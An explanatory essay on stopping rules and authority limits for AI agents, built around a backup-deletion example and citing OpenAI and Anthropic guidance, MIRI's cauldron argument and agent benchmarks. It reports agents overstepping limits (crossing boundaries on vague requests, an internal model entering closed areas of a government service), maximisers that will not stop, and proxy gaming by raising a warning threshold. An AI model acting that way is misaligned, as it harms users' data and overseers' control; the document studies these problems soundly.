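# Stopping rules and authority limits in natural-language instructions to AI agents

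## What an instruction to an agent has to settle

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on what it has seen so far. People instruct agents in ordinary language, and the agents then take actions with real effects, such as deleting files, sending messages and spending money. A stopping rule is a condition that ends a run, such as success, failure or an exhausted budget. An authority limit is a boundary on what the agent may do for the person or organisation it works for, even if it is technically able to do more. When people write these rules and limits down, they usually do so in sentences, but they may not write them down at all.

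When a chatbot misreads a vague request, the user gets a poor answer and can ask again, but an agent may have acted on the misreading before anyone notices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user writes "clean up my desktop." Someone at a software company might make a similar request about a staging server, a machine used to test software before release: "Clear old backups off the staging server and get it under 500 GB." This leaves out most of what an agent needs to know, though a colleague would probably find it clear enough.

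### Model, harness and trace

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Given the request above, it can write a command that would delete a backup, but it can't run that command. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, explains that a model can request a tool, but only a harness can run it. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its history and can block or end a run. Anthropic describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. A tool call is one action the model requests, such as a shell command, a database query or a payment. Calls vary enormously in their effects, and a shell command that empties a directory can be as short as one that lists its contents.

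Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and divide the harness into six components: an interface for observations, a manager for the text the model sees, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state, and a layer for verification and governance. On their account, the model alone does not define which actions are permitted or how the work is validated. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also assigns the harness the decision of when execution may stop. Much of what a user would call the agent's behavior therefore comes from code the user never sees.

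*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) sets out the loop of one harness step by step. At the start the harness fixes the system prompt, a standing text that includes behavioural rules and guidance on the tools. It then assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the model and looks at what comes back. If the output is a final answer, the harness delivers it. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the result to the conversation, checks whether the conversation has grown so long that it needs condensing, and goes round again. (The condensing matters for limits, because a rule that someone wrote at the beginning is part of the text that the harness may shorten.)

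For the backup request, the agent might list the files with their sizes and dates, then check which ones another system has open, then delete one. Each choice depends on the results before it, so nobody has a list of the agent's actions in advance. The run leaves a trace, which is the ordered record of its tool calls and their results. The agent's closing message is separate text from the model and may not match the trace.

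Either the model or the harness can end the loop. In OpenAI's message format, every message from the model includes a yes-or-no field that signals whether to stop and hand back control, and the application keeps calling the model until the signal is yes. The harness can also end the run without that signal, and the common frameworks offer a cap on turns or iterations for this purpose. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as cycling until it completes the task or reaches a bound. Without such a bound, whether the run is finished depends on the model's own judgment.

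### Where instructions come from

The harness assembles text from several sources, and OpenAI gives each message a role: system for OpenAI, developer for the company that built the application, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's output, and tool for whatever a program returned. The application sets these roles, and the model cannot change them. When instructions conflict, system messages override developer messages, developer messages override user messages, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. Tool results have no authority, and neither do quoted text and attached material unless someone with authority has told the model to follow them.

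Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. They are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users, trusted roughly in that order. This order is looser than OpenAI's, and users are entitled to some things whatever an operator says. The two companies agree on tool results. Anthropic wants Claude to treat any instruction inside a document, search result or tool output as information, and to decide what to do about it based on what its principals have asked.

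A tool result cannot widen an agent's permission, but it often determines how existing rules apply. In the backup case, suppose the agent lists the directory and finds a text file that reads "everything in here can go". The file does not authorize the agent to delete anything, because it shows only that somebody once wrote those words, and no principal has said so. Suppose the listing also shows the words "legal hold" beside three of the backups, meaning that the company has to preserve them for a court case. That label has no more authority than the text file, but the agent still has to act on it because the company forbids deleting held backups and the label identifies them.

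Delegation makes it less clear which text an agent should follow. A user who writes "follow the retention policy on our wiki" gives the page some of the user's own authority, including anything an intruder may have added to it. In OpenAI's example of a tampered wiki page, the assistant points out the suspicious parts and asks the user to confirm them.

### Four parts of an instruction

Whoever issues it, an instruction to act has four things to settle.

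- The objective is what the agent should bring about. Stated precisely it becomes a goal condition, a statement about the world that is true exactly when the agent has achieved the task.
- Authority limits mark off what the agent may do on the way there.
- Exception rules tell it what to do when the task cannot proceed as planned inside those limits.
- Stopping rules end the run, whether in success or in failure, on a spent budget, at a deadline or on an order to stop.

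In ordinary speech, people don't separate the goal, the authority limits, the stopping rule and the exception rule, and between colleagues this rarely does much harm. An instruction to an agent has to separate them, because an agent can satisfy one while failing the others. An agent that never makes a tool call stays within every authority limit but achieves nothing. An agent asked to get the staging server under 500 GB can do so with one command that wipes it. The instruction needs an exception rule for conflicts between the goal and the limits, since neither covers that case. It also needs a stopping rule besides success, since a run whose goal is out of reach would otherwise never end.

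OpenAI asks for a similar division, which it calls a "scope of autonomy". Before an agent works on its own, it and the user should share an understanding of which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (time, money, access to data) and when it must pause for clarification or approval. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI suggests putting some of this in fixed fields, such as the allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost, and the rest in free text. These items don't match the four parts exactly, since a list of permitted sub-goals partly states the objective and partly sets a limit, and a pause for approval is an exception rule that also suspends the run.

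An example from OpenAI shows how much such a scope has to add to the user's request. A user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. OpenAI's preferred reply proposes non-stop flights, three nights, airport transfers, a total budget of $4,000 and completion within 24 hours, then asks whether this is right. The user had named neither a budget nor a deadline. The reply still doesn't settle what the assistant should do if no suitable hotel fits the budget. OpenAI's general rule has to cover that case by requiring an agent that cannot finish within its scope to tell the user and seek approval for a wider one.

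OpenAI warns that if an agent's scope is so narrow that the agent must ask for confirmation of trivial steps, users may learn to approve everything without reading.

### Stating a rule and enforcing it

A limit can be a sentence that the model reads or a check that the harness runs. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. An agent may therefore be able to do much more than it has been told to do. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that the agent has access to any command the user could run in the terminal, so if the user's account can delete a backup under legal hold, the agent can too.

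Enforcement happens after the model requests a call and before the call runs. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, each requested call passes through a series of checks. Hooks, small programs that a developer supplies, run first and can refuse the call. A call that a hook approves is still subject to the rules that follow. A rule can remove a tool from the model's view entirely or block only the calls that fit a pattern, such as those that begin with the shell's delete command. Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce these controls to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? The operating system can enforce the limit on what the agent touches even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Under the definition in *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026), software that wraps a model is a harness only if it has at least one control that does not depend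 on the model's obedience.

An enforced rule is not always better than a written one. A harness that blocks the delete command also blocks deletions the user asked for, and a script that removes files by another route would get past the block. To protect exactly the backups under legal hold, the harness needs a machine-readable list of them. The written instruction "delete nothing under legal hold" needs no such list and covers cases nobody foresaw, but it works only as far as the model understands and follows it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same distinction. It calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning a description of intended behaviour, and lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the product's other layers.

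### The backup clean-up in full

The staging server holds 40 weekly backups of 20 GB each, aged 1 to 40 weeks, for a total of 800 GB. The user asked for *under* 500 GB. Deleting 15 backups would leave exactly 500 GB, so the agent needs to delete a sixteenth, which brings the total down to 480 GB.

The agent may delete only backups older than 24 weeks, which are the sixteen aged 25 to 40 weeks. It may not delete any that are under legal hold, which rules out three of the sixteen, or any that production, the company's live system, is using, which rules out one more. The run may use at most 60 tool calls.

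| Limits applied so far | Backups the agent may delete | Space in use after deleting them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 GB |
| Older than 24 weeks | 16 | 480 GB |
| Also not under legal hold | 13 | 540 GB |
| Also not in use by production | 12 | 560 GB |

With the age limit alone, the agent can reach the goal only by deleting all sixteen backups. If one of them were protected, the server would end up at exactly 500 GB, missing the goal. With four protected, the agent can get down only to 560 GB, and it would have to delete those four protected backups to reach the goal.

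The budget leaves room to check every candidate before deleting any. The agent could use one call to list the backups and two to check each of the sixteen candidates for a legal hold and for use by production. Those 33 calls would show that the goal is out of reach before anything is deleted. Twelve single deletions and a final measurement would bring the total to 46 calls. An agent that checks and deletes one backup at a time would discover that the goal is out of reach only after deleting some of them.

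The user's request specified only the server, the figure of 500 GB and the word "old". The agent can find the number, size and age of the backups by looking. It can also find out what production is using, if it thinks to check, and most people would expect it to. Anthropic calls such expectations background desiderata, standards that users hold without stating them and might not mention even when asked about their goals. But the agent can't learn from the server that "old" means older than 24 weeks. A principal has to supply that number, either beforehand in the developer's message or in answer to a question. A principal also has to supply the ban on deleting held backups and some way to tell which backups it covers. The cap of 60 calls is set in the harness, where the user may never have seen it.

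The request also has no exception rule, presumably because the user did not know one would be needed. It does not specify whether the backups should be recoverable after they are cleared off, either. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the preferred reply offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them after a mistake. "Clear off" could likewise mean "move somewhere else", but here it means deletion because nobody has given this agent another place to put the backups.

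The backup request leaves open whether the user wanted the old backups gone or the server below 500 GB, and which matters more if only one is possible. It is also unclear whether an agent may delete anything when "old" comes without a number. A model that has read the rule about legal holds will be four deletions short of its goal, and how reliably it then keeps to the rule has to be tested. It could delete the twelve backups and report 560 GB, or delete nothing and ask, and the user might have good reasons to prefer either. A person or program has to decide whether the run is over, on better evidence than the agent's closing message. The agent might reach its sixtieth call with eight backups deleted and four still to go. Engineers of safety-critical control systems write requirements precisely enough for a program to check, some of them in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true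 at which point in time. How much of the backup request could be written that way depends partly on how precisely a word like "old" can be defined.

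## Objectives with an end point

The part of the backup request about getting the staging server under 500 GB can serve as a goal condition because anyone can check it by measuring the server. The full condition is that the staging server has less than 500 GB in use when the run ends. The time is needed because the backups are weekly. If the server is at 480 GB when the run ends, the condition is met, but the next 20 GB backup brings it to exactly 500 GB, which is no longer under the limit. Keeping the server under 500 GB is a different objective that a single clean-up can't achieve.

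### Four ways to write the backup request

People often give an agent a direction of improvement, a list of steps or a proxy measure instead of a goal condition. A direction of improvement, such as "as small as possible", ranks outcomes but doesn't define any of them as good enough. A list of steps ends when the last step is done, whatever state the server is in. A proxy measure usually changes along with what the principal wants and is easier to check, such as a low-space warning that appears at 500 GB. The table assumes that the agent follows all the limits on the backups, so it may delete only twelve of them.

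| Form | Wording | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal condition | "Have less than 500 GB in use when the run ends." | Find that 560 GB is the lowest it can reach, so the task fails as stated |
| Direction | "Make the space in use as small as possible." | Delete all twelve, then look for other things to remove or compress |
| Steps | "Delete the sixteen oldest backups and report." | Skip the four protected ones, delete twelve and report, with no reason to mention 500 GB |
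| Proxy | "Make the low-space warning go away." | Possibly raise the level at which the warning appears, and delete nothing |

The 60 GB shortfall counts as a failure only because of the goal condition. If the condition were instead "no backup older than 24 weeks remains, except protected ones," the same twelve deletions would be a success. Somebody has to choose between the two conditions before "finished" has a definite meaning.

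*Give Agents Objectives With Boundaries*, a practitioner's short note, recommends stating the outcome, the evidence of success and the limits, and letting the agent choose the steps. It makes an exception for work where the order of steps helps keep it safe, such as destructive operations. For the backups, the instruction can combine a goal condition for the result with one fixed step that requires the agent to check all sixteen candidates before it deletes any.

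### The cauldron argument

Two talks from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the theory of advanced AI, argue that an agent with a goal condition may not stop once the condition is true. Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, and Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, use a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring in water after the cauldron overflows. The argument has five premises.

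1. The agent's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.
2. The agent looks for the action with the highest expected score. That is 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(empty), which is just P(full), the probability that the cauldron is full.
3. P(full) never quite reaches 1. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.
4. The agent has resources to spare, and some use of them would raise P(full) a little.
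5. Nothing in the score counts against using them.

Fetching another bucket therefore always has a higher expected score than stopping. In Soares's version, a broom that is already 99.9% sure it has succeeded will still use whatever resources it has left to reduce the remaining 0.1% of doubt. Yudkowsky concludes that a score of 1 or 0 does not imply that the agent will do a finite amount of work and then be satisfied.

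The score looks modest because it has a maximum and gives the broom no extra points per bucket. Soares attributes the problem to premise 2, because maximising the expected score turns a bounded goal into an open-ended one. Separately, both talks point out that the score omits nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as whether the workshop floods or somebody dies. The two problems make each other worse, since an agent that stopped after a moderate effort would seldom reach the states where the omissions matter.

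Suppose the only limit on deleting backups is their age, so that sixteen deletions bring the server to 480 GB. The agent measures it and is 99.9% sure that the goal condition holds, but not certain, because the measuring tool may be out of date or another program may still hold a deleted file open, so that its space is not yet free. A seventeenth deletion would add a 20 GB margin. The age limit forbids that deletion but doesn't remove the incentive to make more certain of the goal, so an agent of the kind in premise 2 would turn to actions that nobody had forbidden, such as clearing logs or switching off the job that makes new backups.

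Premises 3 and 4 are hard to dispute, but whoever writes the score chooses whether premise 5 holds. If each further action lowered the score by 0.001, the agent would stop at 99.9%, since it could gain at most 0.001 by going on.

Premise 2 is more contentious. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function (a consistent scoring of outcomes) can be led through a cycle of choices that loses it money, so a sufficiently advanced agent will behave as if it had one. That may be right, but the utility function could also penalise effort, and an agent with such a function would be just as consistent and would still stop. People who ask a language model to clean up a server also don't program it to score the outcome 1 or 0, so experiments are needed to find out whether it behaves like a maximiser. The argument does expose a gap in the instruction, because a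 goal condition specifies what has to be true but not how sure the agent has to be that it is.

### Satisficing, thresholds and penalties

A satisficing agent accepts any action whose expected score reaches a set minimum, rather than looking for the best one. If the score can only be 1 or 0, the minimum is a probability of scoring 1, say 99%. Deleting sixteen backups would meet this minimum, so the agent may do that and stop. Wiping the whole server would also meet it, and satisficing gives the agent no reason to prefer the milder plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) raises the further objection that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, since that can be a very effective way to reach the minimum.

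A probability threshold can also serve as a stopping rule, under which the agent must stop at 99%, whereas under satisficing it may stop there but doesn't have to. This answers the cauldron argument, because the last 1% no longer has any value. However, the rule doesn't restrict what the agent does before it reaches 99%. It also relies on the agent's own estimate, so an overconfident agent stops too soon, and checking the condition independently is a separate problem. With four of the sixteen backups protected, the agent can't reach the threshold.

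A penalty for side effects changes premise 5. Yudkowsky writes the score as 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full and 0 − Impact if it is empty. For the backups, Impact could be 0.01 for each one deleted. Sixteen deletions that reach 480 GB then score 0.84, and doing nothing scores 0. The agent stops there unless a seventeenth deletion would raise the probability of success by more than one percentage point.

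The 0.01 penalty for each deletion was chosen for another purpose, and it has effects that its designer may not have intended. If the agent keeps to all the limits, twelve deletions leave the server at 560 GB and score −0.12, so the highest-scoring plan is to delete nothing, even though the user may have preferred the twelve deletions. If the score omits the limits and nothing else enforces them, deleting all sixteen backups still scores 0.84, because deleting a backup under legal hold carries the same penalty as deleting a worthless one.

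Measuring impact on the world in general is much harder than counting deleted backups, and Yudkowsky goes through two attempts. The first counts how many parts of the agent's model of the world an action disturbs. It stops working once the agent learns that moving any particle affects every other through gravity, because every action then carries the same penalty. The second measures how much the world differs from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent with that penalty might cancel out the good effects of its work, for instance by curing a patient's cancer and making sure the patient still dies. In a chaotic system such as the weather, where any action changes everything later on, it would have no reason to hold back. It might also trick people into believing that it had done nothing.

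### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design that needs no measure of impact. It starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each available action or plan. The probabilities might reflect how likely a person is to carry out each one. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score and keeps the top ones that together hold a share *q* of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

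Every plan in the kept share becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, apart from a possible adjustment at the cut-off, and every other plan drops to zero. So no plan is ever more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The bound follows for any cost that is never negative:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

With *q* = 0.1, the agent picks from the top tenth, and its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. With *q* = 0.01, the factor is 100. The bound holds even if nobody specifies the cost, which is its main advantage over a penalty. MIRI adds that the design can avoid the objection to satisficing, because handing the job to a maximiser is bizarre and therefore unlikely under the base distribution.

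In the backup example, the base distribution is the plans that competent administrators would carry out. If 2% of these plans break one of the limits to get below 500 GB, at an average cost of $50,000, and the rest cause no damage, the expected cost under the base distribution is $1,000. The bound for *q* = 0.1 is then $10,000.

The quantilizer would incur all of that $10,000. The goal can't be reached within the limits, so only plans that break a limit score 1, and all of them land in the top tenth. They make up 2 of the 10 percentage points that the quantilizer keeps, so it picks one of them 20% of the time. At *q* = 0.01 it keeps only these plans and causes the damage every time. The guarantee is weakest when higher-scoring plans are also more harmful, which happens whenever a goal conflicts with a limit that the score leaves out.

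The bound is uninformative when it allows at least as much harm as could possibly happen. At *q* = 0.1, this is true of any mishap with a fixed cost that occurs in a tenth or more of the base plans. The bound is also inadequate if ten times a small chance of disaster is still too much. If the agent quantilizes each tool call separately and the harm depends on the combination of calls, the factor of 10 grows to 100 after two calls and 10⁶⁰ after sixty. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design that could be built.

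A cap on tool calls is a cruder way to bound effort for agents in use now, and it works whether or not the agent is a maximiser. It does not bound harm, since a single call can wipe a server.

### When the request leaves something out

In the cauldron argument, the agent at least has the right goal condition. Requests often omit that condition or a limit. Researchers have tested this by removing parts of complete instructions and running agents on what is left.

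Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks for *AM-Bench* and wrote seven versions of each: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context (the inputs and surroundings the agent needs to know about) or the constraints were vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the intended task and kept to the intended constraints. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instruction.

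| Version | Completed | Kept to constraints | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
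| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The zero in the last row is unsurprising. The evaluators checked for constraints that the agent had never received, and the tasks included tools that violated them, so a very low figure was likely. The completion rate of 77.5% is more informative. It is slightly higher than with complete instructions, so a missing constraint did not slow the agents down or make the work look unfinished. A missing goal usually did leave the work unfinished, which the user can at least notice.

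In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests much closer to the backup clean-up. They took 69 kinds of task from the work of running software, such as deleting stale branches or expired files, and wrote 32 wordings of each. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran without confirmation prompts, and a program compared the state of the system before and after.

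How clearly the request identified its target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of cases when the request named a unique target, but in only 8.6% when the target was vaguest, as with phrases like "the old one" that fit several candidates. In 75.1% of those vaguest cases, the agent acted on something it should have left alone. Higher stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread to a shared or live system. Across the five combinations of model and harness, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this range as a share of all runs, for which the correct range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Each task has a single correct action, so some defensible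 alternatives may count as errors, and two of the three models were small.

### How often agents notice, and what an answer is worth

An agent may notice a gap in its instructions without asking about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, sorts responses into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing. Counting only the responses that ask therefore understates how often agents notice gaps. When the agent's task is to delete something, though, an assumption stated after the deletion is of little use.

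Ji and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v4 asked the user in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, in Claude Code, asked in 44.5%. The rate also varied with the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but in 10.5% in OpenCode. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain. The rate didn't rise steadily as the intended action became less certain, and the stakes had little effect. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that sees several candidates can ask which one the user means, but an agent that knows only that an action is dangerous has no specific missing fact to ask about.

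Training can make agents ask about vague instructions more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when a question is worthwhile. In one test set, the agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Across clear and vague instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents benefit from having their questions answered. The researchers deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 incomplete versions. They gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. This user was a language model that had the missing information and answered only questions about it. On 100 tasks that required various outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every complete task. It did so on 47% of the incomplete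 versions when it could not ask questions, and on 78% when it could. The perfect score on complete tasks is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only tasks that this model and two others could pass, but the 22-point gap that remained after asking is still informative.

Asking more often did not always produce larger gains. On those tasks GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but both gained 32 points. On software repairs Gemini 3 Flash never asked. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies programming tasks, counts a question as useful if its answer affects the result and the user can supply that answer. "How old is old?" meets both conditions. "Which backups are under legal hold?" meets the first, but a developer who wants to free disk space may not know the answer.

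The studies seem to disagree about whether vague wording is worse than missing information. Pu and colleagues observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the information could make the gap visible. Huang and colleagues found lower success when information was missing than when it was vague. The results may differ because agents in the Huang study received no replies, and a run counted as unfinished if the agent stopped to ask. When Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers, success was higher with a missing goal (36.6%) than with a vague one (31.6%).

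Constraints are the exception, because agents seldom ask about them and so answers can't help much. The estimated gain was only about 3 percentage points, whether the constraints were vague or missing. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state permitted operations and data access before the required result. In the backup request, an agent might well ask what "old" means. But if nobody has mentioned legal holds, it is much more likely to delete all sixteen backups, measure 480 GB and report success than to ask about them.

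## Authority limits and implied permission

An agent that deletes all sixteen old backups without knowing about legal holds has not disobeyed anyone. But whether it had permission to delete them depends on what the user's silence about legal holds meant. The user's account being able to delete them does not show that the agent had permission, since the same account could also delete the other 24.

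### Capability, access and authority

Capability is what the agent can do with its tools, such as write a correct delete command. Access is what its credentials let it reach. Credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as grounds for carrying out a request. Authority is what the principal permits. In the backup example, the agent has the capability and access to delete all 40 backups but the authority to delete only 12. Unless the harness blocks the deletion, only the agent's restraint protects the other 28.

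In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list. The keys provide access and the list sets the objective, but neither defines what the person is authorized to do. This rarely causes trouble between people, because a house-sitter can infer that she isn't supposed to read the letters in the desk.

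An agent that is good at finding credentials or software flaws can give itself more access. According to Mint, one of OpenAI's internal models was looking for public statistics, had trouble finding them, and got into areas of an Australian government service that are closed to the public. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026. An agent may also have authority to do a task but lack the access it needs. A user might tell an agent to clear backups from a server that the agent can't log in to, but permission to do that job doesn't include permission to use a colleague's password.

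### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Courts have long had to decide what one person may do on another's behalf when the instructions don't cover the situation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out the US rules, which judges have developed case by case. Under its definition, an agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done.

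An agent has express authority for the acts its principal names, and implied authority for whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. For example, an administrator who is told to clear old backups has implied authority to log in, list the files and measure the disk afterwards.

Apparent authority lets an agent commit the principal to a deal with an outsider even when the principal has not permitted it. Suppose a shop owner privately tells a salesman not to go below $100, and the salesman sells for $80 to a customer who doesn't know about the limit. The sale binds the owner if the owner's own conduct, such as putting the salesman behind the counter, gave the customer good reason to think the salesman could set the price. The salesman has still broken his instructions and may have to compensate the owner for the loss.

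These categories apply to AI agents only by analogy. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the program can't be an agent in the legal sense, and people and companies bear the consequences of what it does. The rules about authority can still serve as a standard for how an AI agent should read its instructions.

### Testing the "reasonable understanding" standard

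Under the Restatement, a principal's words have the meaning the principal intended if the agent knows that meaning. Otherwise, they mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean, given the context, the agent's duty to the principal and any circumstances the agent has notice of. Notice includes facts the agent should know in order to carry out its duties.

Suppose the backup agent has only the user's one-line request and no stated limits. The directory listing shows "legal hold" beside three backups. A reasonable administrator seeing this would not take "clear old backups" to cover those three, so the agent has no implied authority to delete them. The listing doesn't mark the backup that production is using, but a competent administrator would know that a live system might depend on one and would check, so the agent should check too.

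The instruction doesn't define "old". Twelve weeks, six months and a year are all reasonable cutoffs, though a one-year cutoff would cover none of the backups, since the oldest is 40 weeks old. A reasonable person would ask which cutoff was meant.

One advantage of the standard is that an outsider can apply it to a trace without having to establish what the model believed. The trace shows what the agent had seen before it acted, and an experienced administrator can judge how a careful person would have read the request at that point.

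The phrase "in the agent's position" is harder to apply. An employee remembers last year's lawsuit, but a model has its training and the text the harness kept. If the harness shortened the conversation and dropped the "legal hold" labels, the model no longer had them when it issued the delete command. It seems fairer to the user to apply the standard to the model and harness together, because the user relies on both and didn't choose what to drop.

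People also follow the standard partly because they can lose a job or a lawsuit if they don't. A model can lose neither, so developers have to train the behavior in or enforce it from outside. A court applies the standard after the event, with time to hear both sides, whereas a harness has to allow or refuse a tool call before it runs.

### Two readings of silence

When its instructions don't mention an action, an agent could assume that it may take the action, or that it may not without permission. Either assumption gives the wrong result in the case of the backups if the agent follows it strictly.

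Take the permissive reading first, with all the limits in place. The agent has deleted the twelve eligible backups and the server stands at 560 GB. The limits concern deletion, and nobody has mentioned compression. The 24 newer backups take up 480 GB, so shrinking each of them by a little more than 12.5% would bring the server below 500 GB without touching the four protected ones. The user might be delighted. Or the program that restores backups might not accept compressed files, and nobody would find out until the day they needed one. (Compression tools also commonly write a new file and then delete the original, so it isn't even clear that the ban on deleting newer backups leaves compression open.)

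The same reading would let the agent copy backups to a paid storage account, switch off the weekly backup job, or remove the "legal hold" label from three files and then delete them as ordinary old backups. A user who wants to prevent these actions would have to anticipate each one.

Under the restrictive reading, the request permits the agent only to clear old backups. The agent may not check what production is using, even though that check would protect production. If the agent asked permission before each of the 32 checks and twelve deletions, the user would get 44 questions, and the server would stay at 800 GB if nobody answered.

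The user can see that a server is still full and fix it tomorrow, but may not discover a wrongful deletion until it is too late to reverse. Even if the user is unlikely to object, the agent has good reason to ask when the action could destroy valuable data, and hardly any when the worst outcome is a few minutes of wasted time. So it makes sense for the agent to treat silence as permission to look at something, but not as permission to do something it can't undo.

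OpenAI found that misbehavior in its coding traffic came partly from models treating anything not forbidden as allowed. Such an agent isn't defying a rule it has read, so repeating the existing rules more firmly wouldn't help. When Huang and colleagues left out the constraints in some runs, the agents carried on at full speed, which fits the same pattern.

Under agency law, implied authority depends on the objective, so neither reading holds. An agent told to clear backups may check production, because that is incidental to clearing them safely, but may not switch off the backup job. Compression could be argued either way. In the worked example the agent may only list, inspect, measure and delete, so 560 GB remains the lowest it can reach.

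### What a complete limit states

A limit that leaves as little as possible to interpretation has seven parts.

- The resource is what the agent may act on: here, backups on the staging server that are older than 24 weeks, free of any legal hold and not in use by production.
- The action is what the agent may do to it. It may inspect and delete, but not move, compress or relabel.
- The amount caps the total. Sixteen deletions would be a sensible ceiling, since that many would reach the goal.
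- The duration is how long the permission lasts, which is this run and not next month's clean-up.
- The right to delegate settles whether the agent may hand any of the work to another agent. This one may not.
- Somebody has to be able to widen the limit. The user can change the 24 weeks, but only whoever is responsible for legal holds at the company can release a held backup.
- Revocation is how a principal takes the permission back, for instance by telling the agent to stop or by cancelling its credentials.

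Colleagues seldom state the last four, because their jobs and their employer's rules already cover them. Even a stated amount needs care, because a limit of $100 per purchase allows five purchases of $90, totaling $450, unless a second limit caps the sum.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec puts its rule on scope of autonomy at the "root" level, so neither developers nor users can switch it off. The agent must stay within the agreed scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest, and only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope. Every sub-agent it delegates to must keep to the same scope and obey later changes to it, including orders to stop.

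OpenAI interprets an instruction's silence differently depending on the action. It prohibits the model from hacking, deceiving, acquiring resources, creating sub-agents or modifying itself unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorizes it. For other matters, the model should consider the intent behind an instruction and make reasonable assumptions where asking is impractical, but it may not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. In OpenAI's example, when a user is having difficulties with a peer, the assistant can advise on how to approach the peer but may never message the peer on its own initiative.

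Actions within the permitted scope also have to be proportionate to the objective and avoid needless side effects. OpenAI wants the model to prefer steps it can reverse over steps the user would have to reverse, and to keep disruption low for other people as well as the user. Before doing something irreversible, the model can save a copy, do a dry run or document what it is about to do. For the backups, a dry run would print the names of the twelve files, but saving copies on the same server would defeat the purpose.

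The fixed fields that OpenAI suggests for a scope suit the London business trip better than the backup clean-up. Deleting a file costs nothing, so a maximum cost doesn't limit deletions. The rule about which backups the agent may delete would have to go into a field for tool constraints or into the free text.

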